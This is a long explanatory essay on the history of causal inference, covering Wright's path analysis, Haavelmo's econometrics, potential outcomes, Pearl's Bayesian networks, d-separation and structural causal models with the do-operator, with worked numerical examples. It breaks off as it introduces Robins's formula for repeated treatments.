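# How Judea Pearl joined causal graphs to structural equations, and how machines came to learn causal graphs from data

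## What did causal equations and diagrams lack before the 1980s?

Causal inference is the part of statistics, and of the sciences that use it, that deals with questions of cause and effect, such as whether a drug shortens an illness, how much a tax lowers spending, or whether a patient would have lived without the operation. Data alone show only which things occur together, and two things can occur together even if changing one would not change the other. Between the late 1980s and 2000, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several others combined two older tools into a mathematical language for such questions. The first was the graph, a diagram of variables and arrows that encodes which variables are independent of which. The second was the structural equation, which geneticists, economists and sociologists had long used to describe how one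 quantity responds to others. With this language, computer programs could also learn causal diagrams from data. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines at Carnegie Mellon University developed much of it in parallel, and the epidemiologist James Robins reached some of the same results by another route.

Researchers had used causal diagrams and equations together since about 1920, so this history has to start with what that combination could and could not do.

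### Seeing and setting

A variable is anything that can differ from case to case, such as a child's exposure to lead or whether a patient smokes. In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, relative to the other variables in the graph. X is then called a parent of Y. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

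Scheines, in *Computation and Causation*, uses the example of tar-stained fingers and lung cancer, which are correlated because smoking causes both. Smoking is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even when neither affects the other. Among people with the same smoking habits, stained fingers carry no further information about cancer, so stains and cancer are conditionally independent given smoking. A doctor who sees stained fingers has good reason to worry about the patient's lungs, but removing the stains would not prevent cancer.

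The same gap can be put into numbers. Scheines gives two equations, meant as an illustration and not as estimates, for a child's lead exposure, the family's socioeconomic status (SES) and the child's IQ:

Lead = 10 − 2.0 × SES + noise

IQ = 100 − 0.273 × Lead + 1.0 × SES + noise

These are structural equations. Each describes how the variable on the left is determined by its direct causes and a disturbance, or "noise", which stands for every unmeasured cause. The first equation can be rearranged as SES = 5 − 0.5 × Lead + 0.5 × noise, which is valid algebra but absurd as a causal claim, since removing lead paint from a house does not raise the family's status. The diagram shows the causal direction, which the equals sign does not, with arrows from SES to Lead, from SES to IQ and from Lead to IQ.

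Scheines does not specify the size of the disturbances. Suppose that SES and the lead noise are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the IQ noise is independent of both. The variance of Lead is then 2² × 1 + 1 = 5, and its covariance with SES is −2. A child with one more unit of lead therefore comes, on average, from a family 2/5 of a unit lower in SES, which lowers IQ by 0.4 points in addition to the effect of the lead itself. An analyst who regresses IQ on Lead alone finds a slope of −0.273 − 0.4 = −0.673. But an agency that lowers lead exposure by one unit without changing SES would raise IQ by only 0.273 points.

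| | Average IQ at Lead = 10 | Average IQ at Lead = 15 | Change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the lead level | 97.270 | 93.905 | −0.673 |
| Setting the lead level | 97.270 | 95.905 | −0.273 |

In the 1990s, Pearl introduced the notation do(Lead = 15) for setting Lead to 15 from outside, as opposed to observing that Lead is 15. Earlier researchers did not have this notation. In this example, the analyst can still get the right answer without an experiment, because a regression on both Lead and SES gives −0.273. But the analyst must have measured SES and must know that it belongs in the regression.

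### From guinea pigs to LISREL

The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first diagrams of this kind. He invented his method, path analysis, in 1918 and set it out more fully in 1921. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, reconstructs Wright's 1920 example, on the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Wright wanted to know how much of the variation came from heredity and how much from environment. He could not work this out from a correlation, because it "gives merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence".

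Wright drew arrows to each animal's coat pattern from its genetic constitution, the environment it shared with its litter, and irregularities in its development. Each arrow had a path coefficient, whose square measured the share of the variation due to that cause. If the three causes are independent and have coefficients h, e and d, then h² + e² + d² = 1. Wright's rule for the correlation between two variables was to multiply the coefficients along each path connecting them, then add the products. Two litter mates are connected through each of their parents and through the shared environment, so their correlation is 2a²b²h² + e², where a and b belong to the steps by which genes pass from parent to offspring. Wright derived a and b from Mendel's laws, used the correlations observed in the animals, and solved for the other coefficients. In a randomly mated stock, he attributed 42.2% of the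 variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, leaving almost nothing for the shared environment. The slope in the lead example can be divided in the same way, into −0.273 along the direct arrow and −0.4 along the path through SES.

Wright openly said that he needed both his knowledge of inheritance, which gave him the causal arrows, and data, which gave him the correlations. He also had to assume that every effect was linear, that effects along different paths added up, and that the diagram had no loops.

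Few statisticians took notice of Wright's path diagrams. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, puts much of the blame on Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, who regarded causation as a fetish and correlation as its scientific replacement. Dong thinks this explanation is too simple, because path analysis itself used Pearson's correlation coefficients and Wright's contemporaries had other reasons for doubt: the diagrams were unfamiliar, nobody had rigorously shown their power, and statisticians were not yet used to reasoning from explicit models. Dong's account seems more convincing, if only because the diagrams still lacked a rigorous basis half a century after Pearson's death.

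Economists arrived at the same difficulty through their equations. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published a short article about systems in which two variables affect each other. Bjerkholt (2010), in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, reproduces its equations, of which the simplest pair is

Y = aX + ε₁

X = bY + ε₂

where the disturbances are independent with variances σ₁² and σ₂². One would expect a regression of Y on X to recover a. Haavelmo showed that the slope is instead (bσ₁² + aσ₂²) / (b²σ₁² + σ₂²). With a = −0.5, b = 0.5 and equal variances the slope is exactly zero, although each variable affects the other. (Such a system has a loop, so its graph is not a DAG.)

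Haavelmo took the coefficient a to describe an experiment rather than the slope seen in data. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) wrote that economists who set up such a system "have in mind some actual experiment" that they could at least imagine arranging, even though the economist is usually "a rather passive observer" of the economy. The 1943 article had already used this idea. In its main example, consumption depends on income with coefficient α, but income also includes consumption, so the observed slope of consumption on income is not α. If a government adjusts its own spending to hold income at a chosen level, average consumption follows the theoretical equation, with slope α. Haavelmo got this result by changing the equation for income and leaving the others alone.

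His colleague Jakob Marschak, who directed research at the Cowles Commission in Chicago from 1943, called forecasting events that one cannot control the "meteorological" type of inference, and estimating the effect of a policy the "engineering" type. In a 1941 note to the Rockefeller Foundation, which Bjerkholt quotes, Marschak warned that the two often need numerically quite different coefficients. This is the distinction between seeing and setting, which did not get a symbol until half a century later.

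In 1953 Herbert Simon made the idea more mechanical by proposing to find the direction of causation in a system of equations from the order in which they can be solved. In the lead example, SES has to come first, since nothing else in the model determines it. Its value then fixes Lead (up to noise), and the two together fix IQ. But the order depends on how the system is written. If we replace the lead equation with the sum of the lead and IQ equations, the solutions stay the same, but we have to solve for Lead and IQ together, so neither comes before the other. Simon's ordering is causal only if each equation stands for a separate mechanism.

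Robert Strotz and Herman Wold used that same separateness in 1960. To represent a price that someone fixes from outside, they "wiped out" the equation that normally determined the price, as Pearl recounts in an interview on the history of the field. In the lead example, their method replaces Lead = 10 − 2.0 × SES + noise with Lead = 15 and leaves the IQ equation untouched. The average IQ is then 95.905, as in the table. Haavelmo had kept the equation and added a term to it. Deleting the equation is simpler, and the later graphical version, which removes arrows from the diagram, follows Strotz and Wold.

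The sociologists Hubert Blalock and Otis Dudley Duncan took up path diagrams in the 1960s. Simon and Blalock also found that a diagram could have testable consequences. If X affects Y, Y affects Z, and there is no other connection, then in a linear model the correlation between X and Z must equal the correlation between X and Y times the correlation between Y and Z, however strong the effects are. If those two correlations are 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between X and Z must be 0.3, and data that clearly showed 0.45 instead would count against the diagram. Duncan presented path analysis as an aid to interpretation that made assumptions explicit and open to rejection, not as a method for discovering causes.

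In the 1970s the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog produced LISREL (Linear Structural Relations), a program that fitted a whole system of linear equations to data and reported how well it fitted. But a good fit is weak evidence about the direction of causation. If we reverse all three arrows in the lead diagram, so that IQ affects Lead and both affect SES, a linear model with new coefficients reproduces the correlations perfectly, even though lead does no harm to IQ in that model.

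### Did practitioners forget what the equations meant?

Pearl thinks the users of LISREL "forgot the causal meaning of the equations and thought they were doing statistics". As evidence, he cites a leading social scientist who recommended in 1987 that researchers give up thinking in terms of cause and effect altogether. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) also cites an economist who wrote in 1980 that the usual assumptions about disturbances were mostly "mere definitions" with no necessary causal content.

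Others who knew the field describe it differently. Scheines, who began working with structural equation models in 1982, recalls that practising sociologists and political scientists used them to model causal hypotheses. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman and Pinto (2023) trace a causal model in economics to Haavelmo and his teacher Ragnar Frisch, and treat it as a framework distinct from Pearl's. In *Haavelmo’s Reception*, Hoover (2012) counted citations of Haavelmo's work and found that they recovered only from the mid-1980s, mostly because of Haavelmo's 1989 Nobel Prize. This is consistent with the view that his work was neglected, but a citation count cannot show what economists took their equations to mean.

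Pearl's own article reports that in 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger interpreted the term aX in a structural equation as the expected value of Y "if x were fixed". The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that the term could not mean this, because it differs from the average of Y among cases observed to have that value of X. Both cited Haavelmo. Goldberger had plainly not forgotten the causal meaning, so "forgot" is too strong for the profession as a whole. It would be fairer to say that practitioners disagreed about what the equations meant and had no agreed notation for settling the question.

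### Potential outcomes, a separate tradition

By then statisticians had their own notation, developed independently of diagrams. Jerzy Neyman introduced it in 1923 for controlled experiments. Y₁ is the yield of a plot of land if the farmer fertilises it, and Y₀ is its yield if the farmer does not. These are the plot's potential outcomes, and the effect of the fertiliser on that plot is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe this difference, because each plot is either fertilised or not. If X is 1 when the plot is fertilised and 0 when it is not, the observed yield is Y = X·Y₁ + (1 − X)·Y₀.

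Suppose good plots yield 10 without fertiliser, poor plots yield 6, and fertiliser adds 2 to either. If the farmer treats only the good plots, the treated plots yield 12 and the untreated 6, so the apparent effect is 6, three times the true one. If the farmer instead flips a coin for each plot, the two groups have the same share of good plots on average, and the expected difference is 2. Randomised experiments work because the coin flip is independent of the pair (Y₁, Y₀).

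In 1974 Donald Rubin extended the notation to studies without random assignment. In such studies, the analyst must assume that, among units alike in certain measured respects (soil quality, say), treatment is again independent of the potential outcomes. Heckman and Pinto remark that statisticians largely developed this tradition, and that it starts from statistical experiments, whereas Haavelmo started from thought experiments. It later became popular in economics too. In his Nobel lecture, Imbens (2022) says that a credibility crisis in the 1980s partly motivated his prize-winning work. Potential outcomes defined "effect" precisely without requiring linear equations. But they came with no diagram for working out whether the independence assumption was reasonable in a given case, and Pearl and Rubin's school later argued over whether one was needed.

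### The missing pieces

The most practical lack for people who used path diagrams was a general rule for working out what a diagram implied about data. Simon and Blalock had derived only some of these implications, and only for particular small models. Scheines recalls that as a doctoral student he tried to find out which diagrams implied a constraint that Charles Spearman had used in 1904 to argue for general intelligence. If a single common cause accounts for four test scores W, X, Y and Z, then the correlation of W with X times that of Y with Z must equal the correlation of W with Y times that of X with Z. Scheines would bring Glymour a conjecture, Glymour would produce a counterexample, and they would work through it several times, getting a different answer each time. After most of an hour they sometimes agreed. Glymour eventually suggested that Scheines write a computer program.

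By 1987 their group had a graphical condition for constraints of Spearman's kind. They also had one for vanishing partial correlations (correlations that disappear after controlling for other variables), but it only covered controlling for a single variable. Pearl and his students developed the general rule, d-separation, while working on a different problem in computer science.

All of this work still concerned linear models, and Scheines described the tradition as "stuck in linear land". This was a limitation because Wright's multiplication of coefficients makes sense only if each arrow has one number. If lead does more damage to poor children than to rich ones, no single number describes the arrow from Lead to IQ. Correlation is also a poor measure of dependence when effects can be nonlinear. If X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and Y is its square, X determines Y completely,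 yet their correlation is zero. Medicine and social science have many yes-or-no variables and thresholds, which straight lines approximate roughly at best.

There was also no notation for intervention. Probability theory had a standard way to write the chance of a low IQ given an observed lead level of 15, but none for the chance if someone set the level to 15. Pearl attributes much of the trouble to this. Nobody can write "mud does not cause rain" in the language of probability, which can express only that the two go together. Haavelmo, Marschak, and Strotz and Wold all understood the difference between observing a value and setting it, and each found a way to use it in calculations. But their equations looked just like regressions, so they had to explain in words which they meant.

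## What did Bayesian networks contribute?

The general rule for reading independences from a diagram came out of artificial intelligence, where Pearl wanted to give expert systems a sound way to handle uncertainty. Expert systems were programs that used a specialist's knowledge to diagnose or advise. They typically stored that knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has this symptom, suspect that disease". The rules held only some of the time, and the conclusion of one often fed into another, so the programs had to combine many uncertainties, which most did with improvised formulas. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), Pearl called it a myth that a respectable program "must distort, modify or ignore at least some principles of probability calculus".

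Programmers had a practical reason to avoid probability theory, though. The textbook starting point is a joint distribution, a table with the probability of every combination of values. For n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, the table has 2ⁿ − 1 free entries. Ten variables need 1,023 numbers, and forty need more than a trillion. Pearl (1986) pointed out in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that even with the full table, finding the probability of a single variable means adding up the probabilities of all combinations of the others. An expert couldn't supply the entries either. A doctor can estimate how often a disease leads to a certain complication, but not how often one exact combination of forty findings occurs.

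### Breaking up the table

A Bayesian network is a DAG together with a probability for each variable given its parents. In an example from Pearl's *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014), the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution over these five variables equals

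P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season, rain) × P(wet | season, rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | season, rain, sprinkler, wet)

where the bar means "given". If we allow only two seasons, so that every variable has two values, the five factors need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, exactly as many as the full table. The saving comes from the graph, which asserts that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its parents. The product then shrinks to

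P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

and needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers. In general, a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers. A network of forty variables with at most three parents each therefore needs no more than 320.

This factorisation also keeps the expert's numbers consistent. An expert who specifies probabilities for every pair of variables can easily contradict themselves. For instance, they might say that among three yes-or-no variables, every pair always differs, which is impossible because at least two of the three must have the same value. If the expert instead specifies the probability of each variable given its parents, any choice of these probabilities multiplies out to a proper joint distribution.

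Other researchers also used such factorisations. In *On the Logic of Causal Models* (1988), Geiger and Pearl credited statisticians, including Steffen Lauritzen and Nanny Wermuth, who called these networks "recursive models" and used them to analyse tables of counts. Decision analysts used influence diagrams, which add nodes for choices. According to Pearl, his own work differed because the computer performed inference along the links of the network, whereas earlier users had drawn the network and then gone back to manipulating formulas.

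### Passing messages

The 1982 paper dealt with trees, in which each variable has at most one parent. Every variable gets its own small processor, which exchanges messages only with its neighbours. In an invented example, a network has one arrow from flu to fever and another from flu to cough. Of a doctor's patients, 10% have flu. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it, and a cough occurs in 60% of patients with flu and 20% of those without it.

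When the doctor finds a fever, the fever processor sends the flu processor the pair (0.8, 0.1), the probabilities of a fever with and without flu. The flu processor multiplies these by its prior probabilities, (0.1, 0.9), and gets (0.08, 0.09). Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives flu a probability of about 47%. The flu processor then sends its new probabilities down to the cough processor, which raises the probability of a cough from 24% to about 39%. If the patient turns out to have a cough, the cough processor sends up its own pair, (0.6, 0.2), and the probability of flu rises to about 73%.

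Such a scheme risks an endless loop. A stronger belief in flu makes a cough more likely, and a more likely cough could then seem to support flu. Pearl avoided this by storing the support each variable receives from above separately from the support from below. The message from flu to cough leaves out whatever cough contributed, so no evidence counts twice. New information spreads through the tree in a single pass, which takes time proportional to the longest path in the tree if the processors work in parallel.

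Allowing only one parent per variable is a severe restriction, since most symptoms have several possible causes. In 1983 Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, extended the method to networks with several parents per variable, provided that at most one path connects any two variables. In their example, a neighbour telephones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the way home he hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The news makes a burglary less likely because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm, even though earthquakes and burglaries are unrelated.

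The method still cannot handle the sprinkler network, because two paths connect the season to the wet pavement. In his 1985 paper *Bayesian Networks*, an early use of the name, Pearl warned that messages could circulate around such a loop indefinitely. One remedy he offered was to assume each season in turn, run the method on the rest of the network, and average the results.

The statisticians Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a more general solution in 1988. They grouped the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, and passed messages between clusters until neighbouring clusters gave the same probabilities for the variables they shared. In the sprinkler network the clusters are {season, rain, sprinkler}, {rain, sprinkler, wet} and {wet, slippery}. The computing time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, and no known method is fast on every network.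 So Bayesian networks made probability calculations practical where each variable has few direct connections, but not in general.

### Reading independence from the arrows

Message passing depends on knowing which variables can affect beliefs about which others. The graph gives some independences directly (each variable is independent of its other predecessors given its parents), and these imply many more. Pearl's rule for finding them all is d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". It follows every path between two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point, and checks whether anything along the path blocks the flow of information. Three variables in a row can connect in three ways.

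| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Rain → Wet → Slippery | Open | Blocked |
| Fork | Rain ← Season → Sprinkler | Open | Blocked |
| Collider | Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler | Blocked | Open |

In the chain, rain makes a slippery pavement more likely. But the factor for slipperiness, P(slippery | wet), does not contain rain, so once we know whether the pavement is wet, learning whether it rained doesn't change the probability that it is slippery.

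The fork is the familiar case of a confounder. If people run sprinklers mostly in the dry season, a running sprinkler is a sign that it has probably not rained. Within one season, rain and the sprinkler are independent, because each has its own factor and the two factors share only the season.

In a collider, two arrows meet at the middle variable, as the arrows from rain and sprinkler meet at wet pavement. Taken by themselves, these three variables have the joint distribution P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler). Summing over wet and dry pavement leaves P(rain) × P(sprinkler), so the two causes are independent when the pavement's state is unknown, but learning whether it is wet makes them dependent.

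People find this last pattern the hardest to believe, so here is an example with numbers. Someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one shows heads. (The 1986 paper has a similar example, with any number of coins and a detector.) The four outcomes HH, HT, TH and TT are equally likely.

- Before anyone hears the bell, the first coin is heads with probability 1/2, whatever the second coin shows.
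- If the bell rings, TT is impossible. Of the three outcomes left, two have heads on the first coin, so the probability rises to 2/3.
- If the bell rings and the second coin is heads, only HH and TH remain, and the probability falls back to 1/2.
- If the bell rings and the second coin is tails, the first must be heads, with probability 1.

So once we know that the bell rang, each coin carries information about the other, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Learning about a consequence of the bell can have the same effect. Suppose a neighbour telephones with probability 0.9 when the bell rings and 0.1 when it does not. Given a call, the first coin is heads with probability 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. If we also know that the second coin is heads, the probability is again 1/2.

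The full rule follows from these cases. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either

1. a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
2. a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants (the variables reachable from it along the arrows) is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, Z d-separates them. Rain and the sprinkler, for example, are connected by one path through the season and another through the wet pavement. Knowing the season blocks the first path, and the wet pavement, a collider, already blocks the second. If we also learn that the pavement is slippery, the second path opens, because slipperiness is a descendant of wetness.

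Colliders matter to anyone who runs regressions, because controlling for one creates a misleading association. Someone who recorded the coins only when the bell rang would find them negatively correlated. In the lead example, controlling for the family's socioeconomic status had the opposite effect and removed a misleading association between lead and IQ. Whether to control for a variable therefore depends on where it sits in the graph, and measuring more variables is not enough to decide which ones to control for.

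### Soundness and completeness

Two things could go wrong with such a rule. It could declare an independence that does not hold, or it could miss one that the graph implies. Pearl's student Thomas Verma ruled out the first in 1986, and Verma and Pearl, in *Causal Networks*, published the proof in 1988. It rests on four properties of conditional independence that the British statistician Philip Dawid had set out for probability in 1979. In words, with some information already given:

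- If X is irrelevant to Y, then Y is irrelevant to X.
- If Y and W together are irrelevant to X, then Y alone is irrelevant to X.
- If Y and W together are irrelevant to X, then W remains irrelevant after we learn Y.
- If Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant to X after we learn Y, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X.

Verma and Pearl built up the graph one variable at a time and showed that at each step these four properties yield every independence implied by d-separation. D-separation is therefore sound, meaning that every independence it implies holds in every distribution that factorises according to the graph.

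Geiger and Pearl proved the converse, completeness, in the same year. For any pair of variables that d-separation leaves connected, they stripped the graph down to one open path, plus the arrows needed to keep it open, and constructed a normal distribution on what remained. This distribution respects all the independences in the original graph, yet the two variables are dependent in it. D-separation therefore finds every independence that holds in all distributions that respect the graph. A particular distribution can have extra independences if its numbers happen to cancel. *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2014), a study of alternatives to ordinary probability, also credits soundness to Verma and completeness to Geiger and Pearl.

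The rule is also quick to apply. Geiger, Verma and Pearl, in *d-Separation*, gave an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. Lauritzen and colleagues had meanwhile found a different test that gives the same answers. It keeps only the variables in question and their ancestors, links any two parents that share a child, erases the arrowheads, and checks whether the known variables cut every remaining path. In the two-coin example, the bell drops out if nobody has heard it, which leaves the coins unconnected. If someone has heard it, the bell stays in and the test links its two parents, so the coins are dependent.

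D-separation does not require linear effects, because the proof of its soundness uses only the factorisation. The variables can be numbers or categories, and the effects can have any shape. For example, if the pavement becomes slippery only when the water on it exceeds a certain depth, rain and slipperiness are still independent given the depth of the water. The bell's response to the coins is also nonlinear, since it combines them by "or" rather than by addition. Unlike Wright's method, d-separation lets a researcher derive testable consequences from a diagram before deciding anything about the form of the effects.

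The rule helped users of linear models as well. Geiger and Pearl showed that it is also complete for partial correlations, which means it finds every partial correlation that the diagram implies must be zero. It works with any number of control variables, whereas the Carnegie Mellon group's condition had allowed only one.

### Were the arrows causal?

The factorisation does not require arrows to run from cause to effect. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates this with fire and smoke. Suppose a building has a fire on 1% of days, and smoke on 90% of days with a fire and 5% of days without one. These three numbers define a network with an arrow from fire to smoke. By Bayes' rule, smoke appears on 5.85% of days, and there is a fire on about 15.4% of smoky days and 0.1% of other days. These three new numbers define a network with the arrow reversed. Both networks give exactly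 the same joint distribution, so they are interchangeable as probability models, even though clearing the smoke would not put out the fire.

In practice, people nearly always drew causes as parents. Kim and Pearl insisted on this, arguing that experts find it easier to judge the probability of a symptom given a disease than the reverse. Causal order also tends to give simpler graphs. With ten coins and a bell, the causal order needs ten arrows, one from each coin to the bell. If the bell comes first, each coin depends on the bell and on all the coins before it, which makes 55 arrows.

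Pearl has since said that his group thought about causation but did not dare to write causal assumptions down, and believed that it was doing statistics. The papers only partly support this, since they are full of causal language. Kim and Pearl defined an arrow from X to Y as "X causes Y", and the 1985 paper defined arrows as direct causal influences. In 1987, Rebane and Pearl described Bayesian networks in the same terms in *The Recovery of Causal Poly-Trees from Statistical Data*. The 1986 paper was more careful. It used the name "causal network" only where people judge the influences to be causal, and allowed that elsewhere the direction of the arrows might be mainly a computational convenience. Geiger and Pearl called the list of independences that defines a graph "causal", and explained the word as an analogy with putting causes before effects in time.

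Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, brought this work together and contains the same mixture. More than a dozen of its headings mention causes or causality, including "Belief Networks and the Role of Causality" and "Causation or Covariation?". But the chapter that introduces Bayesian networks presents them as one of two "Graphical Representations of Probabilistic Knowledge", and the chapter on actions is about decision analysis. No heading concerns what happens to a network when someone sets one of its variables from outside.

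In the *Preface to the First Edition* of *Causality* (2000), Pearl wrote that while working on his 1988 book he had thought probabilities were the foundation of knowledge, and causality "simply provides useful ways of abbreviating and organizing intricate patterns of probabilistic relationships". By 2000 he had reversed this view, and took causal relationships to be fundamental and probabilities to be surface phenomena. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) makes the same distinction between the books, citing the 1988 book for graphs of probabilistic problems and *Causality* for graphs of causal ones. That distinction seems right, because although the early papers used causal words freely, all their calculations were about what to believe after an observation, not what would follow from an action.

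## How were graphs and structural equations joined?

Bayesian networks could not represent interventions, while structural equations could but were nearly always linear. Pearl joined the two in a model where each variable has its own equation, of unspecified form, and the graph shows only which variables appear in each equation.

### One function for each variable

Pearl and Verma used such a model in *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (1991), and Pearl presented it to statisticians in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). Each variable xᵢ gets one equation:

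xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, eᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's parents in the graph, and eᵢ is its disturbance. The function fᵢ can have any form and each disturbance can have any distribution, but the disturbances must be independent of one another. The equations and the distribution of the disturbances make up a structural causal model.

As an invented example, let Z be 1 if a student comes from a well-off family, X be 1 if the student has a private tutor, and Y be 1 if the student passes an exam. Half of the students are well-off. Of these, 80% have a tutor, against 20% of the others. The probability of passing is 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.4Z. To write this as equations, let e_Z be a coin flip (0 or 1), and let e_X and e_Y be numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1:

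Z = e_Z

X = 1 if e_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if e_Y < 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.4Z, otherwise 0

A student's e_Y stands for everything else that affects the result, such as sleep or a lucky choice of questions. Together, the values of Z, X and e_Y fully determine the result. Any table of conditional probabilities can be written as a function of this kind, so the equations fit exactly the same observed distributions as a Bayesian network.

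The analyst makes most assumptions by leaving arrows out of the graph. In Pearl's opening example, which goes back to the statistician William Cochran, farmers fumigate their soil against eelworms, hoping to increase their oat yield. The graph has no arrow from the eelworms present before fumigation to the yield, because the analyst assumes that those worms affect the yield only through conditions after the treatment. Last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted, affects both this year's population and the farmers' choice of which plots to fumigate. If the analyst left it in the disturbances, two of them would be correlated, so the analyst has to add it to the graph as an unmeasured variable.

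### From functions to the factorisation

It takes only a short argument to get from these equations to a Bayesian network. List the variables so that parents come before their children. Every variable earlier in the list than xᵢ is ultimately a function of earlier disturbances, and eᵢ is independent of all of those. So once we know the parents of xᵢ, only eᵢ is still uncertain, and the other earlier variables carry no information about it. This gives

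P(xᵢ | all earlier variables) = P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

and the chain rule then turns the joint distribution into the product of the terms P(xᵢ | paᵢ), which is the factorisation of a Bayesian network. D-separation therefore works on the graph of any such model.

The same argument shows that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects, direct or indirect. This is the causal Markov condition. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines took it as an axiom in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, instead of deriving it from functions. They proved that it holds if adding enough further causes to the graph would make the variables fully determined, and if the causes from outside the system are independent. They assumed that it usually holds for truly random systems too.

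Philosophers had offered several counterexamples, and the book answers most of them by pointing to a variable missing from the graph. In one, a television has a faulty switch that doesn't always turn it on. When the set does come on, it produces both sound and picture, so even if we know that someone has flipped the switch, hearing the sound makes a picture more likely. The switch is the only common cause in the graph, yet knowing its position does not make sound and picture independent. Spirtes and colleagues reply that the real common cause is the closed circuit, which the switch sometimes fails to produce.

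A case that the statistician Udny Yule described in 1903 matters more in practice. Suppose half of all fathers and sons have some attribute, but only 10% of mothers and daughters do, and nobody inherits it. If we pool equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter pairs, about 43% of the children whose parent has the attribute have it too, compared with 30% of all the children. The attribute seems to be inherited because the graph omits a common cause, the sex of each pair. Mixed populations are common, so an analyst who overlooks such a variable can easily find dependences that no arrow in the graph explains.

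Spirtes and colleagues conceded one kind of exception. The condition appears to be false in some quantum-mechanical systems, and no known missing variable explains the failure.

Adding a variable works in each of the everyday examples, but it makes the condition hard to refute, because a defender can always suggest another missing cause. In *Seeing and Doing*, Philip Dawid asks how anyone could be sure that a graph contains all the common causes "without conducting an infinite search over all unmentioned variables". He suggests limiting the search to a stated collection of relevant variables. That seems sensible, and it makes the condition an assumption about a particular graph rather than a general law about all graphs.

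### Deleting one equation

To represent do(X = 1), Pearl used Strotz and Wold's rule: replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave the others alone. (The 1995 paper writes set(X = 1) for this.) If a school gives every student a tutor, the equations become

Z = e_Z

X = 1

Y = 1 if e_Y < 0.3 + 0.4Z, otherwise 0

In the graph, the arrow from Z to X disappears, because family wealth no longer affects who has a tutor. In the joint distribution, one factor disappears:

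Before: P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

After do(X = 1): P(z) × P(y | X = 1, z)

Half of the students are still well-off. With a tutor, well-off students pass with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3, so the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. If the school instead bans tutors, these probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.1, and the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

An observer who only compares students with and without tutors gets different pass rates. By Bayes' rule, 80% of the students with tutors are well-off, so their pass rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Only 20% of the students without tutors are well-off, and their pass rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

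| | Share of well-off students | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing X = 1 (students who have tutors) | 80% | 62% |
| Seeing X = 0 (students who have none) | 20% | 18% |
| Setting X = 1 (everyone gets a tutor) | 50% | 50% |
| Setting X = 0 (nobody may have one) | 50% | 30% |

The observed gap is 44 percentage points, but tutoring itself accounts for only 20 of them.

For a graph of any size, the rule is

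P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xᵢ)) = the product of P(xⱼ | paⱼ) over every variable except xᵢ

for combinations in which xᵢ has the chosen value, and zero for all others. This is the truncated factorisation. An equivalent way to compute it is to divide the ordinary joint probability by P(xᵢ | paᵢ). In a school of 1,000 students, for instance, 400 well-off students and 100 others have tutors. Dividing 400 by 0.8 and 100 by 0.2 gives 500 of each, which is the make-up of the whole school. In effect, each less well-off student with a tutor counts four times as much as a well-off one, to make up for how few of them there are.

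The formula contains neither the functions nor the disturbances, so an analyst who knows the graph and has measured X, all its parents and the outcome can compute the effect of an intervention from observational data. The formula also shows that an intervention can change only the descendants of the variable it sets. When some parents are unmeasured, P(xᵢ | paᵢ) is unknown and the calculation may fail. This was the main problem Pearl set out to solve in his 1995 paper.

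### Robins's formula for repeated treatments

James Robins had published essentially this formula in 1986, without using DAGs. He was studying deaths among workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Such studies are subject to the "healthy worker survivor effect", in which people who fall ill tend to leave the job, so those with the longest exposure are mostly the ones who stayed well.

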